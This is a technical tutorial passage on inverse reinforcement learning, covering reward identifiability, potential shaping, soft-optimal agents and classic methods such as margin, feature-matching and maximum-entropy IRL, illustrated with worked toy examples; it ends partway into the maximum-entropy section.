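# Inverse reinforcement learning and multiscale methods for continuous systems

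## What inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring an agent's goals from records of its behaviour. The agent may be a driver, an animal or a robot. The goals are expressed as a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation or action, with higher numbers being better for the agent. Ordinary reinforcement learning and optimal control are used to find the behaviour that earns the most of a known reward. Control engineers call the inverse problem inverse optimal control, and they usually speak of minimising costs, which are rewards with the sign flipped. Much of the theory assumes a finite number of possible situations. This assumption fits physical systems poorly because their positions and speeds vary continuously and under noise. Multiscale methods are meant to address this by describing such a system coarsely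 first and then in finer detail.

### States, rewards and values

A walker goes home from a station every evening, either across a muddy field or around by a lane. The *states* are the station, the field, two stretches of lane, and home. At the station the walker has two *actions*, field or lane; everywhere else the only action is to carry on. The *transition probability* T(s'|s,a) is the chance that action a in state s leads to state s'. The first stretch of lane always leads to the second, and the second always leads home. After each step in the field, the walker reaches home with probability 0.8 and stays in the mud with probability 0.2.

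The walker also receives *rewards*: −2 for each step in the field, −1 for each step in the lane, and 0 at the station and at home. A *discount factor* γ, here 0.9, reduces later rewards by multiplying a reward t steps away by γ^t. The states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and discount factor make up a Markov decision process, or MDP. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

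A *policy* π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The *value function* V(s) is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect from state s onward. Under the best policy the values satisfy the Bellman equation:

V(s) = max over a of [ R(s,a) + γ Σ T(s'|s,a) V(s') ]

The sum runs over all possible next states s'. The quantity in square brackets, written Q(s,a), is the value of taking action a now and behaving optimally afterwards.

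For the walker, one can solve the equation backwards from home, where V is 0. The field's value satisfies V = −2 + 0.9 × 0.2 × V, which gives −2.44. The second stretch of lane has value −1, and the first has value −1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −1.9. At the station, Q is −2.20 for the field and −1.71 for the lane, so the best policy is to take the lane.

Most problems contain loops, so there is no backward order in which to solve them. The usual method is to guess V, use the guess to compute the right-hand side of the equation, and repeat with the result. This works because each pass shrinks the distance between any two guesses to at most γ times its previous value, as Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Exactly one V therefore solves the equation, and every starting guess converges to it, though slowly when γ is close to 1.

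### The forward problem and the inverse problem

That calculation was the forward problem, which derives behaviour from a reward. The inverse problem is to recover the −2 and the −1 by observing the walker. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines the task as finding the reward that best explains a set of expert trajectories, given an MDP without its reward. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) describes the data for this problem, in which each record holds a state, an action and the next state, but no reward.

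An IRL method starts from these demonstrations, which sometimes record states but not actions. It usually also has the dynamics, meaning the transition probabilities or enough data to estimate them. It can't infer a reward from these without an assumption about how the agent chooses, which AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) treats as central to the subject. For example, if the walker might be seeking out discomfort or choosing at random, we can't tell from a log of evening walks whether they dislike mud.

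In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch split the problem into a statistical part and an inverse part. The statistical part estimates the policy π and the transition probabilities T by counting. For example, the share of evenings on which the walker takes the lane converges to π(lane|station) as the record grows. The inverse part starts once π and T are known perfectly, so any remaining difficulty is not caused by a lack of data.

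### An agent that usually chooses well

The simplest assumption is that the demonstrator always acts optimally. A strictly optimal walker would cross the field only if the two routes tied exactly, so a single crossing otherwise contradicts the model. The assumption also loses information about how strongly the walker dislikes mud, because any field penalty above about 1.56 per step makes the lane the best choice every time and so produces the same records.

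Many IRL methods assume a *soft-optimal* agent instead, one that chooses better actions more often but not always. Formally, the agent maximises reward plus a bonus of λ times the entropy of its policy, −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s), which measures how evenly the agent spreads its choices. Cao and colleagues derive the solution:

V(s) = λ log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/λ)

π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/λ)

The sum runs over actions, and Q has the same form as before but uses this new V for the next state. The log-probability of an action rises in proportion to its long-run value, and V supplies the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

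λ sets how much differences in value affect the choice. At the station, the lane's value is higher by 0.49. With λ = 0.1 the walker takes the lane on 99% of evenings, with λ = 1 on 62%, and with λ = 10 on 51%. As λ shrinks towards zero, the soft-optimal agent approaches the strictly optimal one. For any λ above zero, every action keeps some probability, so no demonstration is impossible under the model.

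The choice frequencies now give information about the size of the gap in value. An observer who sees the walker take the lane on 62% of evenings, and who assumes that λ is 1, can infer that the gap is 0.49. The observer has to assume λ because the choices depend only on the ratio of value to λ, so doubling both would not change them.

The randomness in the agent's choices can be interpreted in two ways. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat the agent's worse choices as random mistakes. In economists' dynamic discrete choice models, the agent optimises exactly, but its payoffs include private shocks that the observer never sees, such as the walker wearing boots tonight. If the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution, which is bell-like, the choice probabilities are identical. Kang proves that, given matching scales, the two models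 share all their equations and cannot be told apart statistically from records of states and actions. The 38% of evenings in the field could therefore be errors or sensible decisions. Working out what the walker wants, rather than only predicting where the walker will go, requires choosing between these interpretations on other grounds.

### Where the question came from

The inverse problem is older than reinforcement learning. In *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, Bellman and Kalaba (1963) started from an optimal policy, asked which criterion functions lead to it, and solved some simple cases. In *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, Kalman (1964) asked for every performance index under which a given control law is optimal. He gave a complete analysis for a narrow class of systems, with linear dynamics, constant coefficients, quadratic losses and a single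 control variable.

Obermayer and Muckler (1965) applied the question to people in *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems*, a contractor report for NASA. They assumed that a person at manual controls is optimising something and tried to compute what it was. They recognised that even an unstable system can be called optimal if the loss function can be chosen freely, so they adopted Kalman's restrictions. They also adopted two further conditions from the same work, that the controls can bring the system from any state to any other and that every part of the state affects the output. The data were inconclusive, although some trends fitted the idea of an optimising operator.

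Economists took up the problem in the 1970s to infer utility from choices. Cao and colleagues trace this line from Keeney and Raiffa's 1976 work on static decisions to Sargent's 1978 study of wages and labour demand over time. Stuart Russell introduced the problem to machine learning in 1998. Arora and Doshi report that he was interested partly in computational models of human and animal behaviour, where nobody can simply write the reward down. In 2000, Ng and Russell published *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, which characterised all the rewards that make a given policy optimal and offered three algorithms for choosing among them. The uses they had in mind were acquiring skilled behaviour from an expert and finding out what a natural system optimises.

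### Acting like the demonstrator, or knowing what it wants

Those two uses need different guarantees. Someone building a controller needs it to perform as well as the demonstrator, but it hardly matters whether the controller's reward is the same as the demonstrator's.

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that a learner can perform nearly as well as an expert without recovering the expert's true reward. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state, R(s) = w·φ(s), with unknown weights w. For a driver, the features might record whether the car has just hit something and whether it is in the middle lane. The value of a policy π is then w·μ(π), where μ(π) lists the expected discounted total of each feature. If the learner's totals lie within a distance ε of the expert's, the learner's value lies within ε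 of the expert's for every weight vector of length at most 1. These vectors include the true weights, so the learner doesn't need to find them, and Abbeel and Ng state that their algorithm may not.

Such applications have grown very large. Rawat and Rust describe a 360-million-parameter model of route preferences that Google researchers fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips, and report that it improved global route quality by 16–24%. They know of no larger published application.

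Abbeel and Ng's theorem is of little use to an economist forecasting the effect of a tax cut. Denmark, for example, has long taxed new cars very heavily, with little variation over the years, so past sales give almost no direct evidence of what a lower rate would do. Rawat and Rust describe how Gillingham and colleagues estimated car buyers' preferences under the high tax and then computed what would happen under other rates. That calculation requires the buyers' actual preferences, not just a reward that reproduces sales under the old tax.

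To score inverse reinforcement learning methods, Arora and Doshi favour inverse learning error, the gap in value between the demonstrator's policy and the learned one, with both judged by the true reward. An error of zero means that the learned policy performs as well as the demonstrator's, but the inferred reward may still be wrong, because a wrong reward can lead to an equally good policy. Calculating the error also requires the true reward, so researchers can use it only in tests where they already know that reward.

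### Why a reward should travel better than a policy

Even a builder who cares only about performance has a reason to want the reward. If roadworks add a third stretch to the walker's lane, a policy copied from the old records still takes the lane. Solving the Bellman equation again with the old rewards shows that the field is now the better route, because the lane's value from the station is now −2.44 while the field's is still −2.20. A soft-optimal walker with λ = 1 would take the lane on 44% of evenings instead of 62%, and the observer can predict this change without having watched the walker during roadworks.

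Arora and Doshi credit Russell with the general argument that a slight change in the surroundings, such as a different level of noise in the transitions, can make a policy useless, whereas the reward carries over and at most needs extending to new states. Abbeel and Ng give the example of highway driving, where replaying an expert's exact trajectory fails because the traffic is different each time. They describe the reward as the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", but they call this a presupposition of the field, and it holds only if the inferred reward is a suitable one. A bonus for turning into the lane would explain the walker's behaviour before the roadworks just as well as a dislike of mud would. After the roadworks, however, that bonus would send the walker down the longer lane, just as the copied policy does. Such a reward often can't be ruled out from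 behaviour alone.

### When states and time are continuous

The walker has five states, but a pendulum has infinitely many because its angle and angular velocity can each take any value in a range. No table can list V(s) or π(a|s) for all of them. Counting visits to each state can't provide frequency estimates either, because a noisy continuous trajectory practically never returns to exactly the same state.

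When time is continuous as well, the noise usually enters as Brownian motion, a mathematical model of random jitter. Its changes over separate intervals are independent of each other, and over an interval of length h the change follows a normal distribution with mean zero and variance h. A common model of a controlled system is

dx = a(x) dt + B(x) u dt + C(x) dω

where x is the state, a(x) is the drift without any control, u is the control, ω is the Brownian motion, and B and C set how strongly control and noise act. Over a short time h the drift and the control move the state by an amount proportional to h, but the noise moves it by an amount proportional to √h. For h = 0.01 the factors are 0.01 and 0.1. Over short intervals, then, jitter swamps the controller's influence, and sampling the same few seconds more finely does little to bring it out; a longer record does. The Bellman equation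 changes as well, into a partial differential equation for V.

One option is to discretise the state space by laying a grid over it, treating each grid point as a state, and using tables again. But the grid can become very large. With 100 points per dimension, a pendulum needs 10,000 states, and an arm with three joints, each with an angle and a velocity, needs a trillion. Rawat and Rust note that, without special structure, one pass of the guess-and-repeat method takes a number of operations proportional to the square of the number of states. Inference multiplies this computation because it typically solves the forward problem again for each candidate reward.

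The alternative is to keep the states continuous and approximate V, either as a weighted sum of K fixed *basis functions*, V(s) ≈ Σ c_k b_k(s), or as the output of a neural network. The solver picks the weights so that the two sides of the Bellman equation nearly agree. Rawat and Rust show that the largest error in V is at most the largest disagreement between the two sides divided by 1 − γ. With γ = 0.99, a disagreement of 0.01 allows an error of up to 1. Some of that error may be harmless, since adding a constant to V does not change the optimal policy. Errors in the shape of V can change the policy, and they depend on the basis. A few broad, smooth functions cannot fit a value function that drops sharply beside an obstacle, while covering the whole space with narrow functions raises K back towards the number of states in the grid.

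## Why behaviour does not determine the reward

A reward that penalises mud and one that adds a bonus for turning into the lane would have produced the same record of the walker's evenings. This ambiguity remains even when an observer knows the policy and the dynamics exactly. Its extent depends on how the agent chooses its actions, and it is greatest when the agent is perfectly optimal.

### Rewards that make a policy optimal

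Suppose a world has two states, A and B, and an agent can either stay in its current state or move to the other. Both actions always succeed. The agent moves from A to B and then stays there. It may like B, or it may dislike A, as Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) note about a similar case in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*.

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell worked out exactly which rewards fit such an agent. They assume that the reward depends only on the state, so R is a list of one number per state. Let P\* be the matrix of transition probabilities under the agent's policy, and P_a the matrix for an agent that takes action a everywhere. The values under the policy satisfy V = R + γP\*V, which gives V = (I − γP\*)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix. The current state pays the same reward whichever action the agent takes.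 The policy is therefore optimal exactly when its actions lead to next states at least as valuable, on average, as any other action would: P\*V ≥ P_aV in every state. Substituting for V gives the condition

(P\* − P_a)(I − γP\*)⁻¹ R ≥ 0 for every action a.

For the agent that settles in B, this reduces to R(B) ≥ R(A). Rewards of 0 for A and 1 for B satisfy it, as do −1 and 0, 100 and 100.01, or 0 and 0. A reward of zero everywhere, or any other constant reward, is consistent with every possible behaviour because it makes all actions equally good. Requiring strict inequalities excludes the zero reward but still admits 0 and 0.0001. According to a proposition in *Towards Generalized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the strict inequalities hold exactly when the policy is the only optimal one.

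The condition consists of linear inequalities, so any positive multiple of a solution is also a solution, and so is the sum of two solutions. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, call the rewards that explain the observed behaviour the *feasible set*. An algorithm that returns a single reward needs a further rule for choosing from this set.

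The feasible set grows if the reward may depend on the action too. A formula in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) describes all such rewards for a perfectly optimal agent. Written out for one state and action, it is

r(s,a) = V(s) − γE[V(s')] − ζ(s,a)

where E averages over the next state s', V is any function of the state, and ζ is zero for the action the agent takes and any non-negative number for the others. ζ measures how much worse each rejected action is, which a perfectly optimal agent's choices do not reveal. With n states and k actions, V supplies n free numbers and ζ supplies n(k − 1). Together they make nk, which is as many numbers as the reward has in the first place. Learning the whole policy rules out many rewards but does not remove a single dimension.

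### Potential shaping

The V(s) − γE[V(s')] part of that formula was familiar from work on a different problem. Engineers often give a learning agent extra rewards to speed up its training, and they need to know which extra rewards leave the best policy alone. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that one can safely add

γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

for any function Φ of the state, which they call a potential. To see why, add up these terms along a trajectory, with discounting. The total is γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) + …, in which everything cancels except −Φ(s₀). The agent can't change its starting state, so every policy's total shifts by the same amount and the ranking of policies stays as it was.

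Bonuses without this form can encourage unwanted behaviour. If a robot earns a bonus for each step towards a goal but no penalty for steps away, it may collect the most reward by moving back and forth. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known "bugs" in reward shaping to bonuses that do not come from a potential. They also proved a converse: without further assumptions about the decision process, any change to the reward other than potential shaping and the positive linear transformations familiar from utility theory may make the resulting policy suboptimal. The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* credit Porteus with a similar result in 1975 and Ng and colleagues with the partial converse.

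The converse concerns reward changes that leave behaviour unchanged in every environment. An IRL observer usually has records from just one environment, where other reward changes may also leave behaviour unchanged.

### The full set for a soft-optimal agent

A soft-optimal agent's choice frequencies narrow the set, and Cao and colleagues identified exactly what remains free. Taking logarithms of the soft-optimal policy gives

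λ log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s) = f(s,a) + γE[V(s')] − V(s)

where f is a reward that may depend on the action. Rearranging, and writing v for the value function, gives

f(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) − γE[v(s')] + v(s).

Every reward that produces π must therefore have this form. Their Theorem 1 adds the converse, that any function v gives a reward that produces π. To check this, define f by the formula for any v, so that f(s,a) + γE[v(s')] equals λ log π(a|s) + v(s). Substituting this for Q in the soft Bellman equation, V(s) = λ log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/λ), turns the right-hand side into v(s) + λ log Σ π(a|s). The probabilities add up to 1, so the last term is zero and v(s) remains. Thus v solves the equation. The solution is unique when γ is below 1, so v is the value function for f, and π is the soft-optimal policy for f.

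Counting free numbers gives the same answer. The reward has nk entries, but the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. That leaves n free numbers in the reward, one per state.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, object to illustrating the ambiguity with a constant reward, because such a reward fits any behaviour only if the agent is perfectly optimal. A soft-optimal walker with a constant reward would take each route on half of the evenings, so a record of 62% in the lane rules that reward out. But setting v to zero shows that the reward λ log π fits any policy that gives every action some probability. A perfect fit is therefore no evidence that the agent is soft-optimal.

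### Two rewards for one behaviour

In the earlier example with states A and B, the agent now chooses each action half the time in both states, with γ = 0.9 and λ = 1. The logarithm of 0.5 is −0.693. The table gives the rewards that follow from two choices of v.

| State and action | Flat reward: v(A) = 0, v(B) = 0 | Deposit reward: v(A) = 0, v(B) = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| A, stay | −0.693 | −0.693 |
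| A, move | −0.693 | −9.693 |
| B, stay | −0.693 | 0.307 |
| B, move | −0.693 | 9.307 |

The deposit reward subtracts 9 when the agent enters B and adds 10 one step later, which is worth 9 at the time of entry. An agent that stays in B receives the 10 and loses 9 again, for a net gain of 1, with another 10 due on the next step. These gains and losses cancel whatever the agent chooses, so it is as indifferent as it would be under the flat reward, and its records look the same.

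Now suppose someone blocks the exit from A, so that "move" leaves the agent where it is. Under the flat reward, both actions still earn −0.693 and lead to the same place, so the agent remains indifferent. Under the deposit reward, "move" still earns 9 less than "stay", but it no longer leads to the refund. A soft-optimal agent then chooses "stay" with probability 1/(1 + e⁻⁹), or 0.9999. The old records give no reason to prefer either forecast.

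The two rewards give different predictions because the table penalises choosing "move" in A rather than arriving in B. If the penalty were for arriving in B, the agent behind the barrier would never incur it, and both rewards would predict indifference again. Ng and colleagues' result holds in every environment because their shaping term depends on where the agent actually arrives. A reward written as f(s,a) averages that term over the old environment's transitions, so it still depends on that environment when the transitions change.

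If the dynamics and the discount factor stay the same, the ambiguity does not affect comparisons between policies. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves that all the rewards in the set give the same difference in value between any two policies. Starting from A, for instance, always staying and always moving each earn a discounted total of −6.93 under both the flat reward and the deposit reward. λ log π is therefore enough to rank policies in the original environment.

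### Watching the agent under other conditions

Cao and colleagues attribute the ambiguity to the way Q combines an action's immediate reward with the value of the states it leads to. Observations that separate these two quantities can remove the ambiguity. Their Theorem 2 covers two soft-optimal agents that have the same reward but different discount factors or dynamics.

The barrier in A provides such observations. It makes both actions lead back to A, so any preference between them must come from the immediate reward. The log-odds of staying over moving equal f(A, stay) − f(A, move), which is 0.9 × (v(B) − v(A)) by the formula above. If the agent still chooses evenly, v is the same in both states and the flat reward is correct, up to a constant. If it stays with probability 0.9999, v(B) exceeds v(A) by 10.

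Observing behaviour under a second discount factor would also distinguish the two rewards. With γ = 0.5, a refund of 10 one step later is worth only 5, which no longer covers a deposit of 9. An agent with the deposit reward would stay in A 98% of the time, while one with the flat reward would still choose evenly.

The general requirement is that the two decision problems be *value-distinguishing*. Write γ̃ and Ẽ for the second problem's discount factor and its average over next states. The requirement is that the equations

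w(s) − γE[w(s')] = w̃(s) − γ̃Ẽ[w̃(s')] for every state and action

have no solution in which both w and w̃ vary from state to state. There are nk equations for 2n unknowns, so the requirement usually holds if the actions have varied enough effects. The two policies then determine the shared reward up to an added constant, which no observation of choices could reveal. It may also turn out that no reward fits both policies, in which case the two agents do not have the same reward or are not both soft-optimal.

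To identify the reward in practice, the dynamics must differ enough for an observer to measure the effect, as well as enough to satisfy the theorem. Suppose that, instead of a barrier, "move" fails once in every thousand attempts to leave A. The agent then stays in A 50.1% of the time under the deposit reward, against 50% under the flat reward. The two problems are value-distinguishing, but an observer would need several hundred thousand visits to A to see the difference. Cao and colleagues therefore advise checking that the system of equations is well conditioned, meaning that small errors in the estimated policies do not cause large errors in the reward.

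The theorem also assumes that the reward stays the same when the conditions change. An experimenter can install a barrier, but must assume that the agent's reward for "move" is the same in front of the barrier as it was before. It is even harder to change an agent's discount factor by a known amount without changing its other preferences.

For perfectly optimal agents, two environments are generally not enough, since each yields only inequalities that the reward must satisfy. Amin and Singh (2016) showed that a series of suitably chosen environments can identify a state-only reward up to scale and an added constant. For example, suppose the worst state's reward is set by convention to 0 and the best state's to 1, and the experimenter wants to find the reward of a state M in between. The agent chooses between staying in M for ever and a gamble that leads permanently to the best state with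 probability p and otherwise to the worst. An optimal agent takes the gamble if p is above M's reward and refuses if it is below. By choosing p to halve the remaining range each time, the experimenter can locate M's reward to within a thousandth in ten environments.

A deadline can substitute for a second environment if the agent is soft-optimal. Kim and colleagues studied deterministic environments where the reward function stays the same until a fixed final step, and Cao and colleagues extended their result to random transitions. At the last step, the agent has no later rewards to consider, so its choice reveals the differences in immediate reward between actions. Its earlier choices then reveal how much more it values one state than another. For an agent that starts in A, two decisions are enough to determine all four rewards up to a constant. But the observer needs many separate runs,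 because each contains only one last step.

### Rewards that depend only on the state

Many studies assume that the reward depends on the state alone. For a soft-optimal agent this is a strong assumption, because the parts of the formula that vary with the action now have to cancel. For any two actions a and b in a state s, v must satisfy

λ[log π(a|s) − log π(b|s)] = γ(E[v(s')|s,a] − E[v(s')|s,b]).

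Cao and colleagues prove that a state-only reward can explain the policy if and only if some v solves all these equations. If an agent chooses evenly in both A and B, the equations give v(A) = v(B), so the two states have the same reward, which rules out the deposit reward. If an agent moves 80% of the time in both states, the equations have no solution, because its choices in A require v(B) to exceed v(A) by 1.54 and its choices in B require the reverse. Unlike soft-optimality alone, the state-only assumption can therefore conflict with the data.

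When a solution exists, it is unique up to a constant only if the agent's actions have enough influence. The exact condition is that no non-constant function of the state has, in each state, the same expected next value under every action. The agent could not affect the expected next value of such a function, so the agent's choices would carry no information about it. For example, suppose a worker's states alternate between morning and evening whatever the worker does. If 9 is added to the reward of every morning and 10 is subtracted from that of every evening, the two changes cancel over each day when γ = 0.9. The worker's choices stay the same, so no record of them can show whether the worker likes mornings.

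For environments without randomness, Cao and colleagues turn this into a test on a diagram of the states. Two states are linked if the agent can reach either one from the same state in one step. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when chains of these links connect all the states. The same test applies to random transitions if the agent has enough independent actions in each state. The example of mornings and evenings fails the test because no state can lead to both a morning and an evening in one step.

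Fu, Luo and Levine had published a similar condition in 2018 for adversarial IRL, which trains a classifier to tell the demonstrator's transitions from the learner's. Cao and colleagues found that the condition was imprecise about the role of actions and fails under some interpretations. In a world with only one action, for example, all states may be linked even though the agent never makes a choice. Kang lists four requirements for adversarial IRL to recover a reward: a state-only reward, deterministic transitions, a condition on how the states connect and how well the data cover them, and training that reaches its exact optimum. If any one of these is missing, the shaping ambiguity returns.

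The rewards in the earlier walker example can't be determined either, because the walker makes only one choice, at the station. The records therefore yield a single number, which isn't enough to fix separate rewards for the field and both stretches of lane. Linearly solvable control problems, on which the multiscale method relies, also assume a state-only cost, but they add a known cost of control and give the agent far more freedom over its next state.

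### Fixing part of the reward in advance

Economists usually proceed differently and specify the reward of one action in each state. In Rust's model of bus maintenance this *reference action* is replacing the engine, whose cost is an input to the model. Kang gives a proof, due to Magnac and Thesmar (2002), that this is enough. If the reference action a₀ has reward zero and λ is 1, the soft-optimal policy satisfies

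V(s) = γE[V(s')|s,a₀] − log π(a₀|s).

This is a linear equation for V with exactly one solution, which the observer can compute from the policy and the dynamics. Theorem 1 then gives every other reward.

Kang calls this assumption a normalisation rather than a restriction, because it doesn't limit the preferences that the model can represent. This holds for fitting existing records, but forecasts still depend on the numbers chosen. If the observer of A and B declares staying to be worth 0 in both states, the result is the flat reward, shifted by a constant, and a forecast of indifference behind the barrier. If the observer instead declares staying to be worth 0 in A and 1 in B, the result is the deposit reward, also shifted by a constant, and a forecast that the agent will almost never choose "move". *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* acknowledges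 that evaluating policies under changed dynamics or discount factors depends on the normalisation. Such evaluations therefore need a true reference value rather than one chosen for convenience.

The same paper's method can replace some of the convention with measurement, because it lets the observer set the average reward in each state over any chosen mix of actions. In medicine, for instance, researchers could base that average on historical records of how patients fared under standard care.

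Another option is to assume that the reward is simple. Shehab and colleagues study rewards that may change during a task, which makes the ambiguity worse by adding a free number for every state at every step. They look for the reward that changes the fewest times while still explaining the policy. Their algorithm starts at the end of the task, extends a constant reward backwards for as long as it can explain the policy, and begins a new one when it can't. They prove that this finds the smallest possible number of changes in polynomial time.

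The test used a five-by-five grid with 50 time steps and five changes of reward. Given the exact policy, the algorithm found all the changes in each of ten trials. When it had to estimate the policy from demonstrations, it needed eight million trajectories to do as well. With 200,000, it found about one change out of five. It needs so much data partly because it estimates a separate policy for each state at each time step.

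In a second experiment, Shehab and colleagues assumed that the reward at every step combines a small number of unknown features. They inferred a reward in an open grid and used it to predict behaviour in a grid with barriers. They scored each prediction by the log-likelihood of trajectories from an agent with the true reward, where higher is better. The true reward scored −1.250 and their inferred reward scored −1.252. Copying the old policy scored −1.285, better than the rewards from two other IRL methods, which scored −1.324 and −1.355. A badly chosen reward can therefore transfer worse than the policy it came from. The comparison somewhat favoured their method, because they had built the true reward from two features and one of the other methods could only produce a reward that is constant over time.

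### General state and action spaces

In a continuous system, one free number per state becomes a free function over the whole state space. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends the earlier theorems to general state and action spaces, for tasks with a fixed number of steps. It proves that two rewards lead soft-optimal agents to the same distribution of trajectories exactly when the rewards differ only by potential shaping and changes to states and actions that the agent visits with probability zero.

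The second kind of freedom does not arise in the two-state example, where the agent visits everything. If a robot arm has a mechanical stop at 90 degrees, demonstrations carry no information about rewards beyond it. If the stop is then removed, the observer has to rely on whatever values the inferred reward happens to have there. Watching a soft-optimal agent with a different reward would not help, because all soft-optimal agents in a given system have the same set of probability-zero states and actions. In a continuous space, any single point usually has probability zero as well, so the reward can be changed at any finite number of such points without affecting behaviour.

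Restricting the reward to a weighted sum of d features reduces the free function to at most d free numbers. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show how to find which ones remain, using the matrix of second derivatives of the optimal value with respect to the weights. The combinations of weights that this matrix sends to zero are exactly those that behaviour can't determine. They don't depend on the true weights, so a researcher who knows the dynamics can compute them before collecting any demonstrations.

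Even a short list of features may leave some ambiguity in the reward. Cao and colleagues analyse a system with one continuous state variable, one continuous action, Gaussian noise and a reward that is quadratic in both variables, with six coefficients. The soft-optimal policy is a normal distribution whose mean is linear in the state, so it is described by only three numbers, the slope and intercept of the mean and the variance. This leaves three degrees of freedom in the reward. One is a harmless added constant, and observing the agent under a second discount factor always determines the other two.

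## How IRL methods choose one reward

IRL methods differ in how they choose among the rewards that fit the demonstrations. Some pick the reward that favours the demonstrator's behaviour over the alternatives by the widest margin, while others use a model of imperfect choice or prior beliefs about which rewards are likely.

### Margins

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell keep only the rewards that make the observed policy optimal. Among these they prefer the reward under which departing from the policy would be most costly. In each state they take the gap between the expected value of the next state under the observed action and under the best alternative, and then they add up the gaps. Doubling every reward would double this sum, so they cap the size of each reward at R_max. They also subtract a penalty for large rewards. With P\* and P_a as in the optimality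 condition, the problem is to maximise

Σ over s of min over a of [(P\* − P_a)(I − γP\*)⁻¹R](s) − c Σ |R(s)|

where a ranges over the rejected actions and c is the weight of the penalty. This is a linear programme, which standard software solves quickly.

For example, suppose an agent in a row of three rooms always moves right and stays in the right-hand room once it arrives. Its only other action is to move left, which has no effect in the left-hand room. With γ = 0.9, the gaps add up to 3.8R(right) − 1.8R(middle) − 2R(left). If R_max is 1, the solution depends on c as follows.

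| Penalty weight c | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.8 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| 1.8 to 2 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 to 3.8 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Above 3.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If someone now locks the right-hand room, the agent should prefer the middle room to the left one under the reward for c = 1.9, but have no preference under the reward for c = 3. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fischer, 2012) describes the usual advice to set c just below the value at which every reward becomes zero. Here that leaves a reward only in the right-hand room. The justification for choosing this solution is its simplicity, and nothing in the records supports it over the other two non-zero solutions.

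Ng and Russell's first test used a five-by-five grid in which the agent travels from the bottom left to the top right and 30% of its moves go in a random direction. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* reproduces their results, which show that the inferred reward became simpler as the penalty grew. The true reward was in a single square, so the test favoured a method biased toward sparse rewards.

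In the mountain-car test, the state is continuous and consists of a car's position and velocity. The true reward is −1 per step until the car reaches the top of a hill, and the inferred reward was a weighted sum of 26 bell-shaped functions of position. Shaz-5 repeated both tests in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Experiments*. The reward obtained was close to the true one in the grid test and had the right structure in the mountain-car test.

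With infinitely many states, a program can check the optimality condition only at a sample of them. If the reward is a weighted sum of a few functions, the only reward that satisfies the condition may be zero everywhere. Ng and Russell therefore allow violations but count them double, a factor that Fischer describes as heuristic.

Margin methods work poorly when the demonstrator makes mistakes, because there may be no sensible reward under which the observed behaviour is optimal. Maximum margin planning (2006) requires the demonstrated path to have a higher reward than each alternative, by a margin that grows with the difference between them, but it allows violations with a penalty. Fischer reports that it still often fails on demonstrations that are far from optimal.

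### Matching features

Abbeel and Ng drop the requirement that the demonstrator be optimal and look for a policy that matches the expert's feature totals. As noted earlier, matching them to within ε also matches the expert's performance to within ε. The proof is short. Let μ(π) be the learner's totals and μ_E the expert's. For any reward weights w of length at most 1,

|w·μ(π) − w·μ_E| = |w·(μ(π) − μ_E)| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε.

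The first inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz, and it depends on w only through its length. The bound works in both directions, so a learner who matches a poor driver will drive about as poorly.

To find such a policy, the algorithm starts with an arbitrary one. It then repeatedly computes the w under which the expert outperforms every policy found so far by the largest margin, finds the optimal policy for that w, and adds it to the list. It stops when the margin falls to ε. Some mixture of the listed policies, which draws one of them at random at the start of each run, then has totals within ε of the expert's. The policies in this mixture are optimal for different rewards, so there may be no single w that explains the expert's behavior.

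Abbeel and Ng prove that the number of rounds grows roughly in proportion to the number of features, k. They also prove that, with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to observe

m ≥ 2k/(ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ)

expert trajectories. Their first experiment used a grid of 128 by 128 squares with 64 features and γ = 0.99. For an error of a tenth of the largest possible total and 95% confidence, the formula gives about 100,000 trajectories. In the experiment, a few were enough to approach the expert's performance.

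In Abbeel and Ng's second experiment, one of them drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles, and the algorithm reproduced all five. One style was to drive off the road on the right and return only to hit cars in the right lane. The driver spent 71% of the time off the road and 29% in the right lane, yet the reward weight behind the learned policy was slightly higher for the lane (0.059) than for off the road (0.056). Abbeel and Ng found that the weights generally made intuitive sense, but their theory guarantees nothing about them.

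### Maximum entropy

Many different policies can match the expert's feature totals. In 2008, Ziebart and colleagues proposed choosing the distribution over trajectories that has the highest entropy among those that match, so that the model adds no preference beyond the features. When the dynamics are deterministic, that distribution is

P(τ) = exp(θ·f(τ)) / Z(θ)

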